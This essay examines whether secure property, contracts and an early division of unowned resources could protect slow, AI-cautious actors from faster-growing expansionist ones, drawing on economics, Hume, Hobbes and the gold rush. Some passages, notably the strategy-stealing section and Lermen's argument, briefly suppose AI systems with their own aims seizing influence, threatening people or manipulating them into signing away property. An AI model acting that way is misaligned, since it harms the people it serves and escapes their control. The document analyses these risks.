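# Property rights and legal order as protection against displacement by faster-growing actors

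## What is the argument that property would protect slower actors?

Property law lets people keep things that stronger or richer neighbours want. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether it could also protect people who decline to hand most of their decisions to AI systems from those who do so. Those who delegate may grow much faster, and the worry is that they would end up with most of the world's resources. One reply is that secure property, enforced contracts and an early division of resources nobody owns yet would let slower actors keep what they own and continue at their own pace.

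Here, a *patient actor* is a person, group or state that chooses to grow or decide slowly and wants to keep what it holds. An *expansionist actor* acquires resources as fast as it can, whatever its purpose. *Displacement* means losing a holding or the use of it. A patient actor is not necessarily poor or hostile to technology. It may use AI daily for translation and bookkeeping but leave larger decisions to people.

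### Why caution may cost growth

The expected gap in growth comes largely from decisions that people cannot check. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, gave an example in a 2018 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that its owner cannot follow. The owner can either approve the design and see whether the results are good, or reject it because they don't understand it. Always rejecting such designs means permanently giving up a large range of things that the AI could have done.

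Checking also takes time, even when it succeeds. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* notes that AI systems could keep asking humans for advice, but this might eventually be too slow or too uncompetitive to be viable. Trading firms already let algorithms buy and sell within narrow limits without waiting for a person, because a delay would get them a worse price.

Patient actors accept these costs because they cannot be sure that an AI system is trying to do what they want. Christiano calls the task of building systems that do so *alignment*. He expected that, until researchers made technical progress on alignment, developers would have to trade off how good an AI is at acquiring influence against how reliably it shares its users' aims, and that competition would push them towards influence. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that if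 delegating to AI is a very efficient way to get things done and nothing else comes close, people who dislike its effects have no obvious way to opt out.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more general version of the worry in *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk. Even if every group had AI systems that served it faithfully, groups that reflect less or take fewer precautions might still win, including when they are making mistakes by their own standards. His extreme case is a "locust-like" actor that wants only to grow and consume. It might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next, which nobody with another use for the galaxy would do. Carlsmith offers this as a possibility that depends on the physics of space colonisation, in which he claims no expertise.

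Nobody knows how wide the gap would be. Christiano suggests in *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* that people working with AI assistants could perhaps form and carry out very sophisticated plans, in which case AI that only helps them with short-term goals may be all they need. A patient actor with such assistants might not fall far behind.

What people own could matter more in the future than it does now. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work people do, might leave many people unable to earn a decent living and greatly raise the share of income that goes to owners of capital. If that happened, a patient actor could not count on wages and would have to live off what it owns.

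### Opting out, and why Christiano thought it would fail

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Robert Wiblin asked Christiano whether a race to develop AI was the main cause of the lack of safety. Christiano answered that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem. He then imagined a world without that pressure, where everyone had some things that were simply theirs and an individual could say, "I have some land and some resources and space, I'm just going to chill". That person could take things slowly and try to understand AI before relying on it.

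The argument is that people rush into a technology they do not trust when they would lose something by waiting. Secure property lets owners wait without that loss, because their land remains theirs whether they adopt AI this year, in fifty years or never.

Such an arrangement would demand much less of other people than a general slowdown. In the same interview, Christiano described how hard it would be for AI developers to hold one another to a safety agreement. A firm could hardly prove its compliance without showing a rival enough to copy its research. Even seeing all the code running on a computing cluster would tell the rival little about compliance unless it had also watched the process that produced the code. A landowner's task seems easier, since it requires only knowing where the boundary lies and noticing when somebody crosses it.

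Christiano did not think the actual world was like this, for two reasons. One was violent conflict. The other was that faster technological progress tends to bring a larger share of resources, because most resources are "just sitting around unclaimed". In his example, one country is ten years ahead of another in technology. Everyone expects the leading country to expand into space first and, over the very long run, to claim more of the resources there. He thought it would in practice claim more on Earth as well.

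In the part of the example that concerns space, the slower country ends up with a smaller share of the whole, even though it keeps all its land and nobody steals from it or breaks a contract with it. It cannot catch up by being careful. A country that waited ten years might also miss the entire transition, because Christiano found it plausible that about two years would separate AI with a very significant economic impact from AI that does literally everything.

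He added the qualification that most people care a lot about having nicer things next year, so many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even without competitive pressure. He guessed that the problem might be a third as large without that pressure. This rough figure refers to the risk from AI in general rather than to displacement, but it still bears on the case for property, because secure title would remove a patient owner's need to hurry without making the neighbours any more patient.

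### Property, contracts and the frontier

*Property* is a right to use a thing, such as a bicycle, and to keep others from using it, usually along with the right to sell it or give it away. In *Space development property rights legal considerations*, a seminar summary, King contrasts property with a commons, which has no owner and includes most of a society's information and ideas. Ownership gives people a reason to look after a thing and helps move it to its most valuable use, but it requires monitoring and enforcement.

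A *contract* is a legally binding promise. Suppose a householder pays a roofer a deposit for a repair, and the roofer never comes. *Enforcement* here means that a court orders the roofer to repay the deposit, and an officer of the court may seize his van if he refuses. The rules, the court and the officer together make up a *legal order*.

Property is *secure* when others respect the owner's title, or somebody makes them respect it, so that the owner does not need to outgrow or outfight them. A frail pensioner can keep her house even though burglars are stronger than she is and developers are richer. A *power differential* is the gap between two parties in what each could take from the other by force or skill. The legal order stops the wide power differential between the pensioner and the burglar from deciding who lives in the house.

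The *frontier* consists of resources that someone can reach, or soon will, but that nobody yet owns. Fish in the open sea are a familiar case. They go to whoever lands them, so the faster fleet gets more without taking a single fish from the slower fleet's hold. Space as a whole is not scarce, but King lists some parts of it that are:

- geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite circles in step with the Earth's rotation;
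- the L4 and L5 points, where a spacecraft can hold its position relative to two larger bodies with little fuel;
- asteroids rich in resources;
- positions that catch the Sun's light.

Displacement can be absolute or relative. If a family farms 10 of the 100 hectares of fields in a valley and a neighbour moves the fence to take two of them, the family suffers *absolute* displacement because its holding shrinks. If the neighbours instead clear forest until the valley has 1,000 hectares of fields, the family keeps its 10 hectares but its share falls from 10 per cent to 1, which is *relative* displacement. Shares would stay constant if all capital earned the same return. Astral Codex Ten discusses an argument in which everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers, so inequality freezes while fortunes grow. A patient actor who declined the advice would presumably earn less.

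### The five conditions

For property to protect a patient actor in the way Christiano imagined, five things have to be true.

1. The owner is content with what it holds.
2. Stronger parties respect its title.
3. Nobody parts the owner from the holding by lawful means.
4. The parties divide unclaimed resources early, or those resources do not matter to the owner.
5. Nothing that others do elsewhere ruins the holding.

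The person in Christiano's example wants some land, some resources and time to think, and loses nothing if the neighbours grow rich. A government that judges its safety by comparing its strength with a rival's has reason to worry if the rival grows faster. So does a community that plans to deliberate for centuries and then do something on a very large scale, because by then its fixed holding may be a tiny part of what exists.

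Writers disagree most sharply over whether the strong would respect the property rights of the weak. Lermen's January 2026 essay *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property always rests on some level of violence and power, and describes property rights as entries in government databases that people already routinely ignore. It gives the example of the Aztecs, who had gold but weaker weapons than the Spanish. Guive Assadi takes the other side in *The case for AI property rights*, arguing that even easy expropriation is unattractive because everyone fears being next once it becomes normal, and because people stop working and investing under the threat.

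Respect for property can also fail without open seizure. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that powerful parties usually prefer a compromise to all-out war, and that the party more likely to win extracts concessions from the weaker one. A patient actor could lose half its land in such a bargain without a war. Evidence that advanced AI systems would avoid war is therefore not evidence that they would leave small owners alone.

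Owners often lose property lawfully. They sell too cheaply, default on a loan secured by their house, or sign papers they do not understand, and the same court that protected their title then enforces the transfer. Lermen's essay argues that an AI system that nominally respected property could likewise "surely" find some legally binding way to get people to sign it all away. The essay supports this only by appealing to the difference in intelligence, which is too little evidence for "surely". Still, better policing would not prevent such losses, because the police would be enforcing the transfers.

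An *advance division* is an agreement on who will own which parts of the frontier, made before anyone can use it. It would give the patient actor a share without a race. Existing law provides no such agreement for space. *Space resources in the evolutionary course of space lawmaking* describes how lawyers still dispute whether anyone may use space resources at all. Without an advance division, ownership depends on speed. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk pointed to a possible race to launch space probes, which would disadvantage people who want to reflect first.

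The last condition concerns *spillovers*, the physical effects of one party's activity on another's holding, such as heat, shade or debris. If someone opens a coal yard next to a laundry, the laundry's owner keeps the building, the land and the title but can no longer keep the sheets clean. The same commenter raised vacuum decay as the most extreme case that physics might allow. In this hypothetical process, empty space would collapse into a state of lower energy and destroy everything the collapse reached. An actor with few resources might be able to set it off, and property boundaries would not stop it.

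The conditions affect one another. A fully content owner does not need the frontier for its own sake. But a neighbour that takes all of it grows more powerful relative to the owner, until the owner finds it harder to count on its property rights being respected. Christiano's country with a ten-year lead could therefore start by claiming only unowned resources and later be able to take other people's property. The following sections test the conditions one by one, starting with how much a slower-growing owner would keep if its property were perfectly secure.

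## If property were secure, what would a slower-growing owner keep?

If nobody steals, the courts enforce every contract, and no neighbour's activity damages anyone else's land, a slower-growing owner keeps its whole holding, which may well grow. Its share of all wealth still falls while others grow faster, unless it owns part of what is growing.

### How fast a share falls

If a slow owner starts with a share s0 of all wealth and grows at rate g, while everyone else grows at a faster rate h, its share after t years is

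s(t) = s0·e^(gt) / (s0·e^(gt) + (1 − s0)·e^(ht))

The numerator is the slow owner's holding, and the denominator is everyone's combined holdings. The formula assumes continuous growth. If growth compounds once a year, (1 + g)^t replaces e^(gt) and (1 + h)^t replaces e^(ht).

If two owners start with 100 units each, and one grows at 2 per cent a year and the other at 10 per cent, then after 50 years of yearly compounding the slower owner has 269 units and the faster owner has 11,739. The slower owner has about 2.7 times what it started with, but its share of their combined total has fallen from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent.

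The slow owner's share falls faster when the gap between the two growth rates is wider. In this example, the slow owner's wealth as a fraction of the fast owner's halves about every nine years. A head start only delays the fall. An owner that began with 90 per cent of all wealth would have about 17 per cent after 50 years. If the fast owner grew at 3 per cent instead of 10, the slow owner's share would fall only from 50 per cent to 38 per cent in 50 years.

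### Owning part of what grows

The slow owner could put half its wealth into assets that earn 10 per cent, such as shares in other people's businesses. If it reinvested all the returns, it would hold about 34 per cent of the total after 50 years. Its share would never fall below a third if the two rates lasted.

| What the slow owner does with its 100 units | Holding after 50 years | Share of the total |
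|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything in assets growing at 2% | 269 | 2% |
| Puts a tenth into assets earning 10% and leaves it there | 1,416 | 11% |
| Puts half into assets earning 10% and leaves it there | 6,004 | 34% |
| Puts half into assets earning 10%, but moves money every year to keep the halves equal | 1,842 | 14% |

The last row describes what many cautious investors do. Each year the owner sells some of its fast-growing shares and buys more of the slow assets, so its whole holding grows at 6 per cent. If the owner instead spent all of the shares' growth above 2 per cent, it would again end up with 2 per cent of the total.

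By the end of the successful case, about 98 per cent of the owner's wealth consists of claims on businesses that other people run. The owner can inspect its own land, but it needs accountants, share registers and courts to find out what a distant company earned and to collect its part. Contractual claims on other people's growth therefore matter more than title to land for an owner that wants to keep its share.

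### Slow growth and patient saving

Economists call a household *patient* if it needs little reward for postponing its spending, which is different from being slow. A monastery that refuses to use AI may spend far less than a company founder who leaves every decision to AI.

A holding grows at roughly its rate of return minus the rate at which its owner spends. If the monastery earns 5 per cent and spends 1, it grows at 4 per cent and outpaces a founder who earns 9 per cent but spends 6, and so grows at only 3. But thrift cannot always make up for a low return. An owner that earns 2 per cent and spends nothing still falls behind one that earns 10 per cent and spends less than 8.

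Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that society would eventually divide into patient households that own all the capital and impatient households that own none. Becker (1980) gave the idea its standard form in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* explains that households in Becker's version cannot borrow against future wages.

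The mechanism works through the interest rate, which is the same for everyone. If the current rate is 6 per cent, a household that saves as long as it earns more than 3 per cent and another that needs more than 5 per cent both keep saving.

1. Both households save, and their savings pay for more machines.
2. Extra machines are less useful when there are not enough workers to run them, so the interest rate falls.
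3. Once the rate is below 5 per cent, the less patient household spends more than its income and runs down its capital.
4. The more patient household continues to save until the rate reaches 3 per cent.

Mitra and Sorger, in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, prove that in an economy of this kind the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time. The other household then lives on its wages, having lost all its capital without any theft or breach of contract.

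The result depends on the details of the model. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) adds a stream of new people who arrive with no wealth. In some equilibria of that model, less patient owners also keep some capital.

The Ramsey-Becker result is encouraging for a slow actor that saves, because deciding slowly does not stop anyone from saving. But the model assumes every household earns the same return. A community that farms its own fields by hand earns whatever the fields yield, and it gets the general rate of return only on what it invests elsewhere.

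### Who would own almost everything after full automation

Wages now limit how far wealth can concentrate. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so as capital accumulates, its return falls and workers become more valuable. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would remove this limit. They define full automation as a state in which machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. Robots could then build and run other robots, so additional capital would remain useful.

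According to the essay, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs, unless governments redistributed wealth. Among them, the winners would be those who saved the most and invested for long-run growth.

An owner's share would also depend on how much risk they took. Under the *Kelly rule*, an investor risks the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For a bet that doubles the stake 60 per cent of the time and loses it otherwise, that is a fifth of the investor's wealth. An investor who never bets does not grow wealthier, but one who stakes everything each time will eventually lose it all. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone had the same opportunities and saving rate, people who invested in roughly this way would almost certainly own nearly everything in the very long run. A patient actor that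 invested very cautiously would lose share for that reason alone.

It would also have no wages with which to rebuild a fortune. According to the essay, a family could essentially never recover from one generation's splurge, and more people will probably use trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital quickly. Such a trust might suit a community that plans to deliberate for centuries, since the trust could reinvest its returns without requiring many decisions.

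In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies that Trammell and Patel jump to an extreme case. For capital to grow without limit, its return must cover depreciation and the reward savers require, no matter how much capital already exists. A shortage of land or energy could prevent this, and so could rapid progress, because each new generation of machines makes the last one obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run much of today's AI, lose about 30 per cent of their value each year. An investor would have to earn about 40 per cent on them before depreciation to make 10 per cent after it. Albrecht thinks capital's share of income might rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stop there.

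If he is right, a slower-growing owner could still earn wages, but its share of wealth could fall anyway. The worked example above depends only on a gap in growth rates, whether or not people have jobs. Albrecht's objection is more relevant to how long a gap of eight percentage points could last.

Land also looks like a better investment if property is secure. According to Trammell and Patel, natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and this figure may stay low for a long time. But they presume it would approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. An owner who kept its land until then could recover much of its lost share, if it could live on its other income in the meantime.

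### Can small investors get the best returns?

Rich investors often earn more than others on each dollar. Trammell and Patel point out that much of each year's growth comes from young firms that are still private, so only founders, early employees and private investors benefit from it. A large fund can pay experts to assess a start-up's secret technology, but a household can't. Trammell and Patel put private firms' share of American corporate capital at 8 per cent in 2000 and 19 per cent now. They suspect that if a few people owned nearly everything, not many firms would pay to go public just to raise money from everyone else.

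Most households also own the wrong assets for this purpose. Real estate, typically the family home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house plays no part in producing computers, robots or energy. The wealthiest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, while the poorer half own 1 per cent.

Trammell was more optimistic in Patel's 2026 interview, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. He said it was "already not that hard to index", meaning to buy a small piece of every company through a fund. Excluding tiny companies, well under 20 per cent of the market value of American companies was private. He expected the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long.

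Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company had set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares on offer for ordinary investors. The offer price was $83. Investors who had to buy on the exchange paid more, as the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it might have to issue. A household can now share in Anthropic's future growth, but earlier investors took the gains from its years as a private company.

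The shares carry little power over the company. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the vote, while a trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust. A community that thought Anthropic was moving too fast could profit from that speed as a shareholder but could not reduce it. If it bought shares in the offering, it would also help pay for the expansion.

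A country that does not build AI faces the same choice on a larger scale. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, described two possibilities to Patel. AI might resemble electricity, whose benefits went largely to the businesses and households that used it, in which case Nigeria could share in the gains by buying a broad index of companies. But if AI resembled social media, where the platforms kept the profits, Nigeria would need to own the right few firms, which are hard to choose in advance. Trammell recommended that developing countries start investing now, either through a state fund or by subsidising their citizens' purchases, while still training workers.

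### Copying the expansionist

A patient actor could grow as fast as everyone else, instead of relying on property, and decide later what to do with the results. Christiano has examined whether this would work when some of the competitors are AI systems with aims of their own. Suppose such systems control 1 per cent of the world's resources, and people with loyal AI systems control the rest. The people could divide into 99 groups, each controlling 1 per cent and using the same methods as the disloyal systems. By symmetry, each group should do as well as those systems, so people would expect to keep 99 per cent of the resources.

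The premise behind this, which Christiano calls the *strategy-stealing assumption*, is that whatever strategy an AI system uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can use an equivalent one. The influence has to be flexible, like money, energy or computing power, because people do not yet know what they will want it for.

This looks well suited to people who want to think first. A loyal AI system could acquire resources at full speed while its owners deliberated. It would need to spend only a tiny part of them on keeping the owners alive and in charge. But Christiano also listed many ways in which the assumption could fail, and several of them bear especially on slow or reflective actors:

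- **Trust.** A group cannot copy a strategy that depends on AI if it has no AI system it trusts to carry the strategy out.
- **Survival.** People need food, air and protection from disease. An AI system that needs none of these can take risks, or make threats, that a human group cannot match.
- **Contact with others.** People who want to reflect in peace must still learn what is happening elsewhere, and they may meet very persuasive AI systems when they do. Cutting themselves off would protect them from manipulation but would make it harder to compete.
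- **Simple goals.** It is easier to check whether an organisation has produced more energy than whether it has helped people to work out what is good. Groups with simple goals may therefore find it easier to build institutions and to cooperate.
- **Other wants.** People care about more than long-run influence, and they spend time and money on the rest.

Secure property would rule out some of these dangers, such as an attack on a rival's food supply. It would not make an untrustworthy AI system trustworthy or a complicated goal easy to measure. Nor would it help people who want to live in a particular way. A village that wants to farm by hand would defeat its own purpose if it replaced its fields with robot factories, but it could own shares in somebody else's factory and keep farming.

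### Who loses when a share falls?

An owner with modest wants may lose nothing. In the example, its holding grows 2.7-fold, and it can buy more of most things than before. Trammell told Patel that if capital became productive enough to replace many workers, interest rates would probably be high or machine-made goods would be getting much cheaper. Either way, even small savings would buy a lot. This wouldn't help people without savings, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

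Owners who are content with what they have lose their share of wealth faster, because they have little reason to save more, while owners who always want more capital keep reinvesting. Trammell thinks that those who keep reinvesting would end up with most of the wealth in the long run. Imas answered that many rich people in the past bought things or built libraries once they had made their fortunes. If future rich people do the same, the gap will grow more slowly.

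An owner who values every additional resource equally loses a great deal by growing slowly. Trammell's example is a utilitarian who would use wealth to create new happy beings and could always create more. Ending up with 269 units when 11,739 were possible means giving up 98 per cent of what this person could have done, and secure title to the original 100 units does little to make up for that.

A falling share of wealth also hurts anyone who needs to buy things in fixed supply. Suppose the amount of seaside land is fixed and all owners spend the same fraction of their wealth on it. Total wealth in the example rises 60-fold, so the price of the land does too. The slow owner has only 2.7 times as much money, so it can buy less than a twentieth of the land it could have bought at the start. Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to compete for the most beautiful beaches but to take no interest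 in ordinary houses around Kansas City. An owner content with such a house would be largely safe from this competition.

Human attention could become scarce in the same way. Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell a lot, but bids for the AI-made print didn't change. If people feel similarly about nurses and teachers, rich buyers could raise the price of a human nurse beyond what slow owners can afford. Slow owners could earn some of that money back by doing such work themselves, at least while they were young and healthy.

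## What makes the strong respect the property of the weak?

A slower-growing owner can live well on a small share of the world's wealth only if its stronger neighbours leave that share alone. Some will do so out of conscience or habit. But an owner that plans centuries ahead cannot count on the conscience of everyone who might come to power, so it matters whether a purely selfish neighbour would also gain from respecting property.

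### Hume's weak creatures and Hobbes's Foole

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that rules of property exist only because they are useful. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would bother to decide who owned what. After a shipwreck, nobody blames a survivor for grabbing another person's plank.

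Hume imagined rational creatures who live among people but are so weak in body and mind that they can never resist, or make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain people at all, and the creatures could own nothing. They would keep their possessions only by permission and hand over whatever people wanted. The paper *Hume on Resentment* notes that such creatures are rational enough to obey orders and resent their position, but they have no part in the conventions that create rights and do not benefit from them.

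The threshold for being owed justice is low, since the creatures Hume excludes are incapable of *all* resistance. Animals are his clearest example. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had "tempted us to imagine" a gap like the one between humans and animals, so that Europeans threw off every restraint of justice towards them. His wording suggests that the gap was smaller than Europeans supposed, but this did not protect the Indians. His last example is women, whom many nations barred from owning property. He thought that men had enough force to maintain this tyranny while united, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance.

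A century earlier, Thomas Hobbes had started *Leviathan* (1651) from a different place, arguing that people are roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining forces with others in the same danger. In a later chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he answers an imaginary opponent, the "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. The Foole's best case is a gain large enough to let the person who breaks the agreement ignore other people's power afterwards.

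Hobbes replied that nobody can stay safe without allies. Someone who openly thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can join or stay in an alliance only if the others make a mistake, and it would be foolish to stake one's life on that. He also argued that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed in seizing a kingdom, and that if he does succeed, he teaches others to do the same to him.

This is a good answer as long as the cheat needs allies. But the Foole was asking about a gain that would leave the cheat with no need for them, and Hobbes says only that nobody can reasonably expect to make such a gain. That was plausible when people were about equally strong, but it would be less plausible if one party had grown far stronger than the rest. In any case, Hobbes did not want to rely on prudence alone. He thought property could not exist until some power could punish people by more than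 they gained from breaking their agreements.

### Gold miners without a government

California's gold miners had to work out property rules with almost no government help. According to *The California Gold Rush* (Umbeck 1977), the military governor abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining rights in February 1848, less than three weeks after the discovery of gold, without replacing them. He could hardly have enforced new rules, because his soldiers earned $7 a month and kept deserting to the mines.

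Nearly every California miner carried a gun, yet there was little violence in 1848, when a miner who found one place crowded could move upstream. Tens of thousands of people arrived the next year, and good ground became scarce. Miners then met and agreed on how much land each could claim, and they helped one another keep intruders off.

In Umbeck's theory, violence was the alternative to agreement. He assumed that miners were about equally good with guns, so the larger group would win any fight. This would explain why miners settled the terms by majority vote in all of the nearly 200 agreements he collected. On one river bar, the first arrivals had staked out large claims, but newcomers then outnumbered them. The newcomers called a meeting, and the majority cut the claims to forty feet. The earlier owners could not resist, though they got first choice of the smaller plots.

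Kimbrough (2011), in *Invasion, Self-Defense and Third-Party Enforcement*, summarises a later paper in which Umbeck argued that miners first received land in proportion to their fighting ability. Equally strong miners would therefore get equal plots. If one miner were a thousand times stronger than another, the weaker one could expect about a thousandth as much land, unless somebody else fought for him.

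Even among equals, property may not have been very secure. Clay and Wright, in *Gold Rush Legacy*, found that claim jumping, or taking over a claim somebody else has staked, became the most common way to acquire a claim. The rules often favoured a jumper who would work the ground sooner. *Order Without Law?*, another paper on the same mining codes, found that the codes gave as much attention to the rights of jumpers as to those of holders, which led to constant insecurity and lawsuits.

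The rules were especially hard on slow owners. According to Umbeck, a miner at Jackass Gulch forfeited his claim if he was absent for five days once there was enough water to work it, unless he was ill or had a reasonable excuse. A miner who wanted to leave the gold in the ground while deciding what to do with it would have lost it within a week.

### Fighting as an economic choice

Economists have also studied property without an enforcer by treating force as one more way to use resources. Each party can spend its time growing food or making weapons, and who gets the food depends on the weapons each party has. As Kimbrough reports, Skaperdas (1992) showed that the parties may cooperate if they expect fighting to achieve little.

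In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Jack Hirshleifer argued that the weaker side in a conflict often does surprisingly well because, being poorer, it has less to lose by shifting effort from production to fighting.

Suppose one party has 99 units of resources and another has 1. Each divides its units between production and arms, and the two then share everything they produce in proportion to their arms. The weaker party does best by spending its whole unit on arms. The stronger party does best by spending 9, because with more arms it would lose more from lower production than it would gain from a larger share. It produces 90 units and keeps 81. The weaker party, which started with 1 unit, gets the other 9.

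Suppose the stronger party's arms are also a thousand times more effective. It then needs to spend only about 0.3 units on them, and the weaker party ends up with about 0.3 units, less than a third of what it began with. In this model, an opponent with far more effective arms is more dangerous than one that is much richer.

Both results depend on the parties sharing the goods in proportion to their arms. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) study a harsher world in which a stronger person can take anything from a weaker one without using up any resources. Suppose Anna is stronger than Ben, and Ben is stronger than Cara. There are three houses, and each person can use only one. Anna takes the house she likes best, Ben takes his favourite of the other two, and Cara gets the last. This is an equilibrium because nobody prefers a weaker person's house to their own.

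The outcome is efficient in the economist's sense, since nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off, but that does not protect Cara. Only the order of strength matters, so she is as helpless against someone slightly stronger as against someone far stronger. She keeps her house because Anna and Ben can each use only one and prefer the ones they have.

Piccione and Rubinstein call their notion of power "crude and extreme", and their basic model leaves out alliances, which were Hobbes's main reason for thinking the weak could resist. They also limit how much each person can consume. Without that limit, the strongest would take everything. They agree that a limited desire for wealth is implausible, but they set aside motives such as status and political influence, as standard market models do. Cara would therefore be in danger from an actor that always wants more,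 like the "locust-like" one in Carlsmith's talk.

In his closing comments to the paper, Rubinstein adds that when everyone knows who is stronger, the stronger can persuade the weaker to give up goods without a fight. A long peace between unequal neighbours is therefore poor evidence that the weaker one's property is secure, because the weaker one may be giving way each time.

### When respect pays

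Neighbours usually meet again, so a party that seizes something today may suffer for it later. Suppose that seizing a holding brings a one-off gain G, after subtracting the cost of the fight. From the next period onwards, the seizer loses L in every period, for example because its victim no longer trades with it. The seizer gives a weight d, between 0 and 1, to the next period, so a loss of 1 in the next period matters as much as a loss of d today, and a loss of 1 in the period after that matters as much as d² today. The later losses add up to

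L × (d + d² + d³ + …) = L × d/(1 − d)

A purely selfish neighbour respects the holding only if this is at least as large as G.

If d is 0.95, then d/(1 − d) is 19. Suppose the net gain from seizing is 90. If the seizer loses only trade worth 2 a period, its total loss is 38 (2 × 19), so seizure is profitable. If other parties also impose penalties worth 5 a period, the loss rises to 133 (7 × 19), and seizure is no longer profitable.

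| What the seizer expects to lose | d | Total cost | Does seizing 90 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade worth 2 a period | 0.95 | 38 | Yes |
| Trade, plus penalties of 5 a period | 0.95 | 133 | No |
| Trade, plus an even chance of those penalties | 0.95 | 85.5 | Yes |
| Trade, plus those penalties for ten periods only | 0.95 | 76 | Yes |
| Trade, plus penalties of 5 a period | 0.9 | 63 | Yes |

The last row shows that the weak are safer beside a strong neighbour who cares about the distant future. An expansionist actor that plans for millions of years might therefore respect property more reliably than a government that expects to lose the next election. But it might also expect to outgrow everyone who could punish it, as in the fourth row, where the penalties stop after ten periods.

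A larger gap in power makes every part of the condition harder to meet. The stronger party wins more easily, so G rises. It can make for itself what it used to buy from the owner, so the loss of trade matters less. Outsiders' penalties also hurt it less, and the outsiders may be afraid to impose them.

In the example, the owner's protection comes mostly from outsiders, so the owner needs to know why they would help. Hobbes's answer is that they do not want a proven cheat as an ally, and Guive Assadi's case for property in a world with AI rests on a similar fear of being the next victim. But punishing someone is a burden that each outsider would rather leave to the others. Kimbrough simulated agents who searched a grid for a resource. The agents differed in whether they invaded other agents' claims, defended their own and helped to defend their neighbours', and the more successful types became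 more common. Agents who enforced other agents' claims were rare in every setting. Such a simple simulation cannot show how real states or courts would behave, but it suggests that owners should not take outsiders' help for granted.

Meeting the condition also makes respect possible but does not guarantee it. If nobody expects anyone else to punish a seizure, each outsider may do nothing, and the seizer goes unpunished. Expectations can also protect owners. In a model by Hafer (2006), which Kimbrough describes, possession is a sign that the owner has won earlier fights, so challengers leave the owner alone. A patient owner who has never had to fight would give no such sign.

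The owner could instead make its holding less valuable to take. If it could destroy 60 units of value before the seizer arrived, the seizer's net gain would fall from 90 to 30, and the loss of trade alone would be enough to deter the seizure. But the owner would have to convince its neighbour that it would wreck its own home once it could no longer keep it.

### Why a rising party cannot bind its later self

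The stronger party's promise to respect property can also be hard to believe. The condition for respect has to hold in every period, and a party that grows faster than everyone else may expect the condition to fail one day. Such a party has a *commitment problem*, meaning that it cannot make its promise believable because it will later gain by breaking it.

War wastes lives and money, so there is usually some division of the disputed goods that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they do not agree to it. One of his answers is that a rising state may sincerely promise not to use its future strength against its neighbour, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is stronger. The neighbour may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

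Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power are behind several apparently different explanations for war. In a simple version of his condition, V is the total value of what two parties are dividing, now and in the future. The declining party can expect to get W by fighting now, and the rising party can expect to get R by fighting in the next period. Peace breaks down if

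W + d × R > V

The rising party will not settle for less than R in the next period, because it could get that much by fighting. So the declining party can get at most V − d × R from peace, even if it takes everything in the current period. If W is larger than that, the declining party does better by fighting now.

Suppose a territory yields 10 a period and d is 0.9, so the stream is worth 100. A war destroys a fifth of this value and gives the winner the remaining 80.

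1. The declining party has a 70 per cent chance of winning now, so W is 56.
2. In the next period, the rising party will have an 80 per cent chance, so R will be 64, which is worth 57.6 today.
3. The two add up to 113.6, which is more than 100.
4. In peace, the declining party can get at most 100 − 57.6 = 42.4, so it attacks.

The war is a waste for both parties, and the rising one can expect only 24 from it. If the rising party could bind itself to leave its neighbour 55 of the 100 from the next period onwards, the neighbour's prospects would be worth 59.5 today and the rising party's 40.5, so both would do better than in a war. But the neighbour already knows that in the next period the rising party could get 64 by fighting and would have no reason to accept 45.

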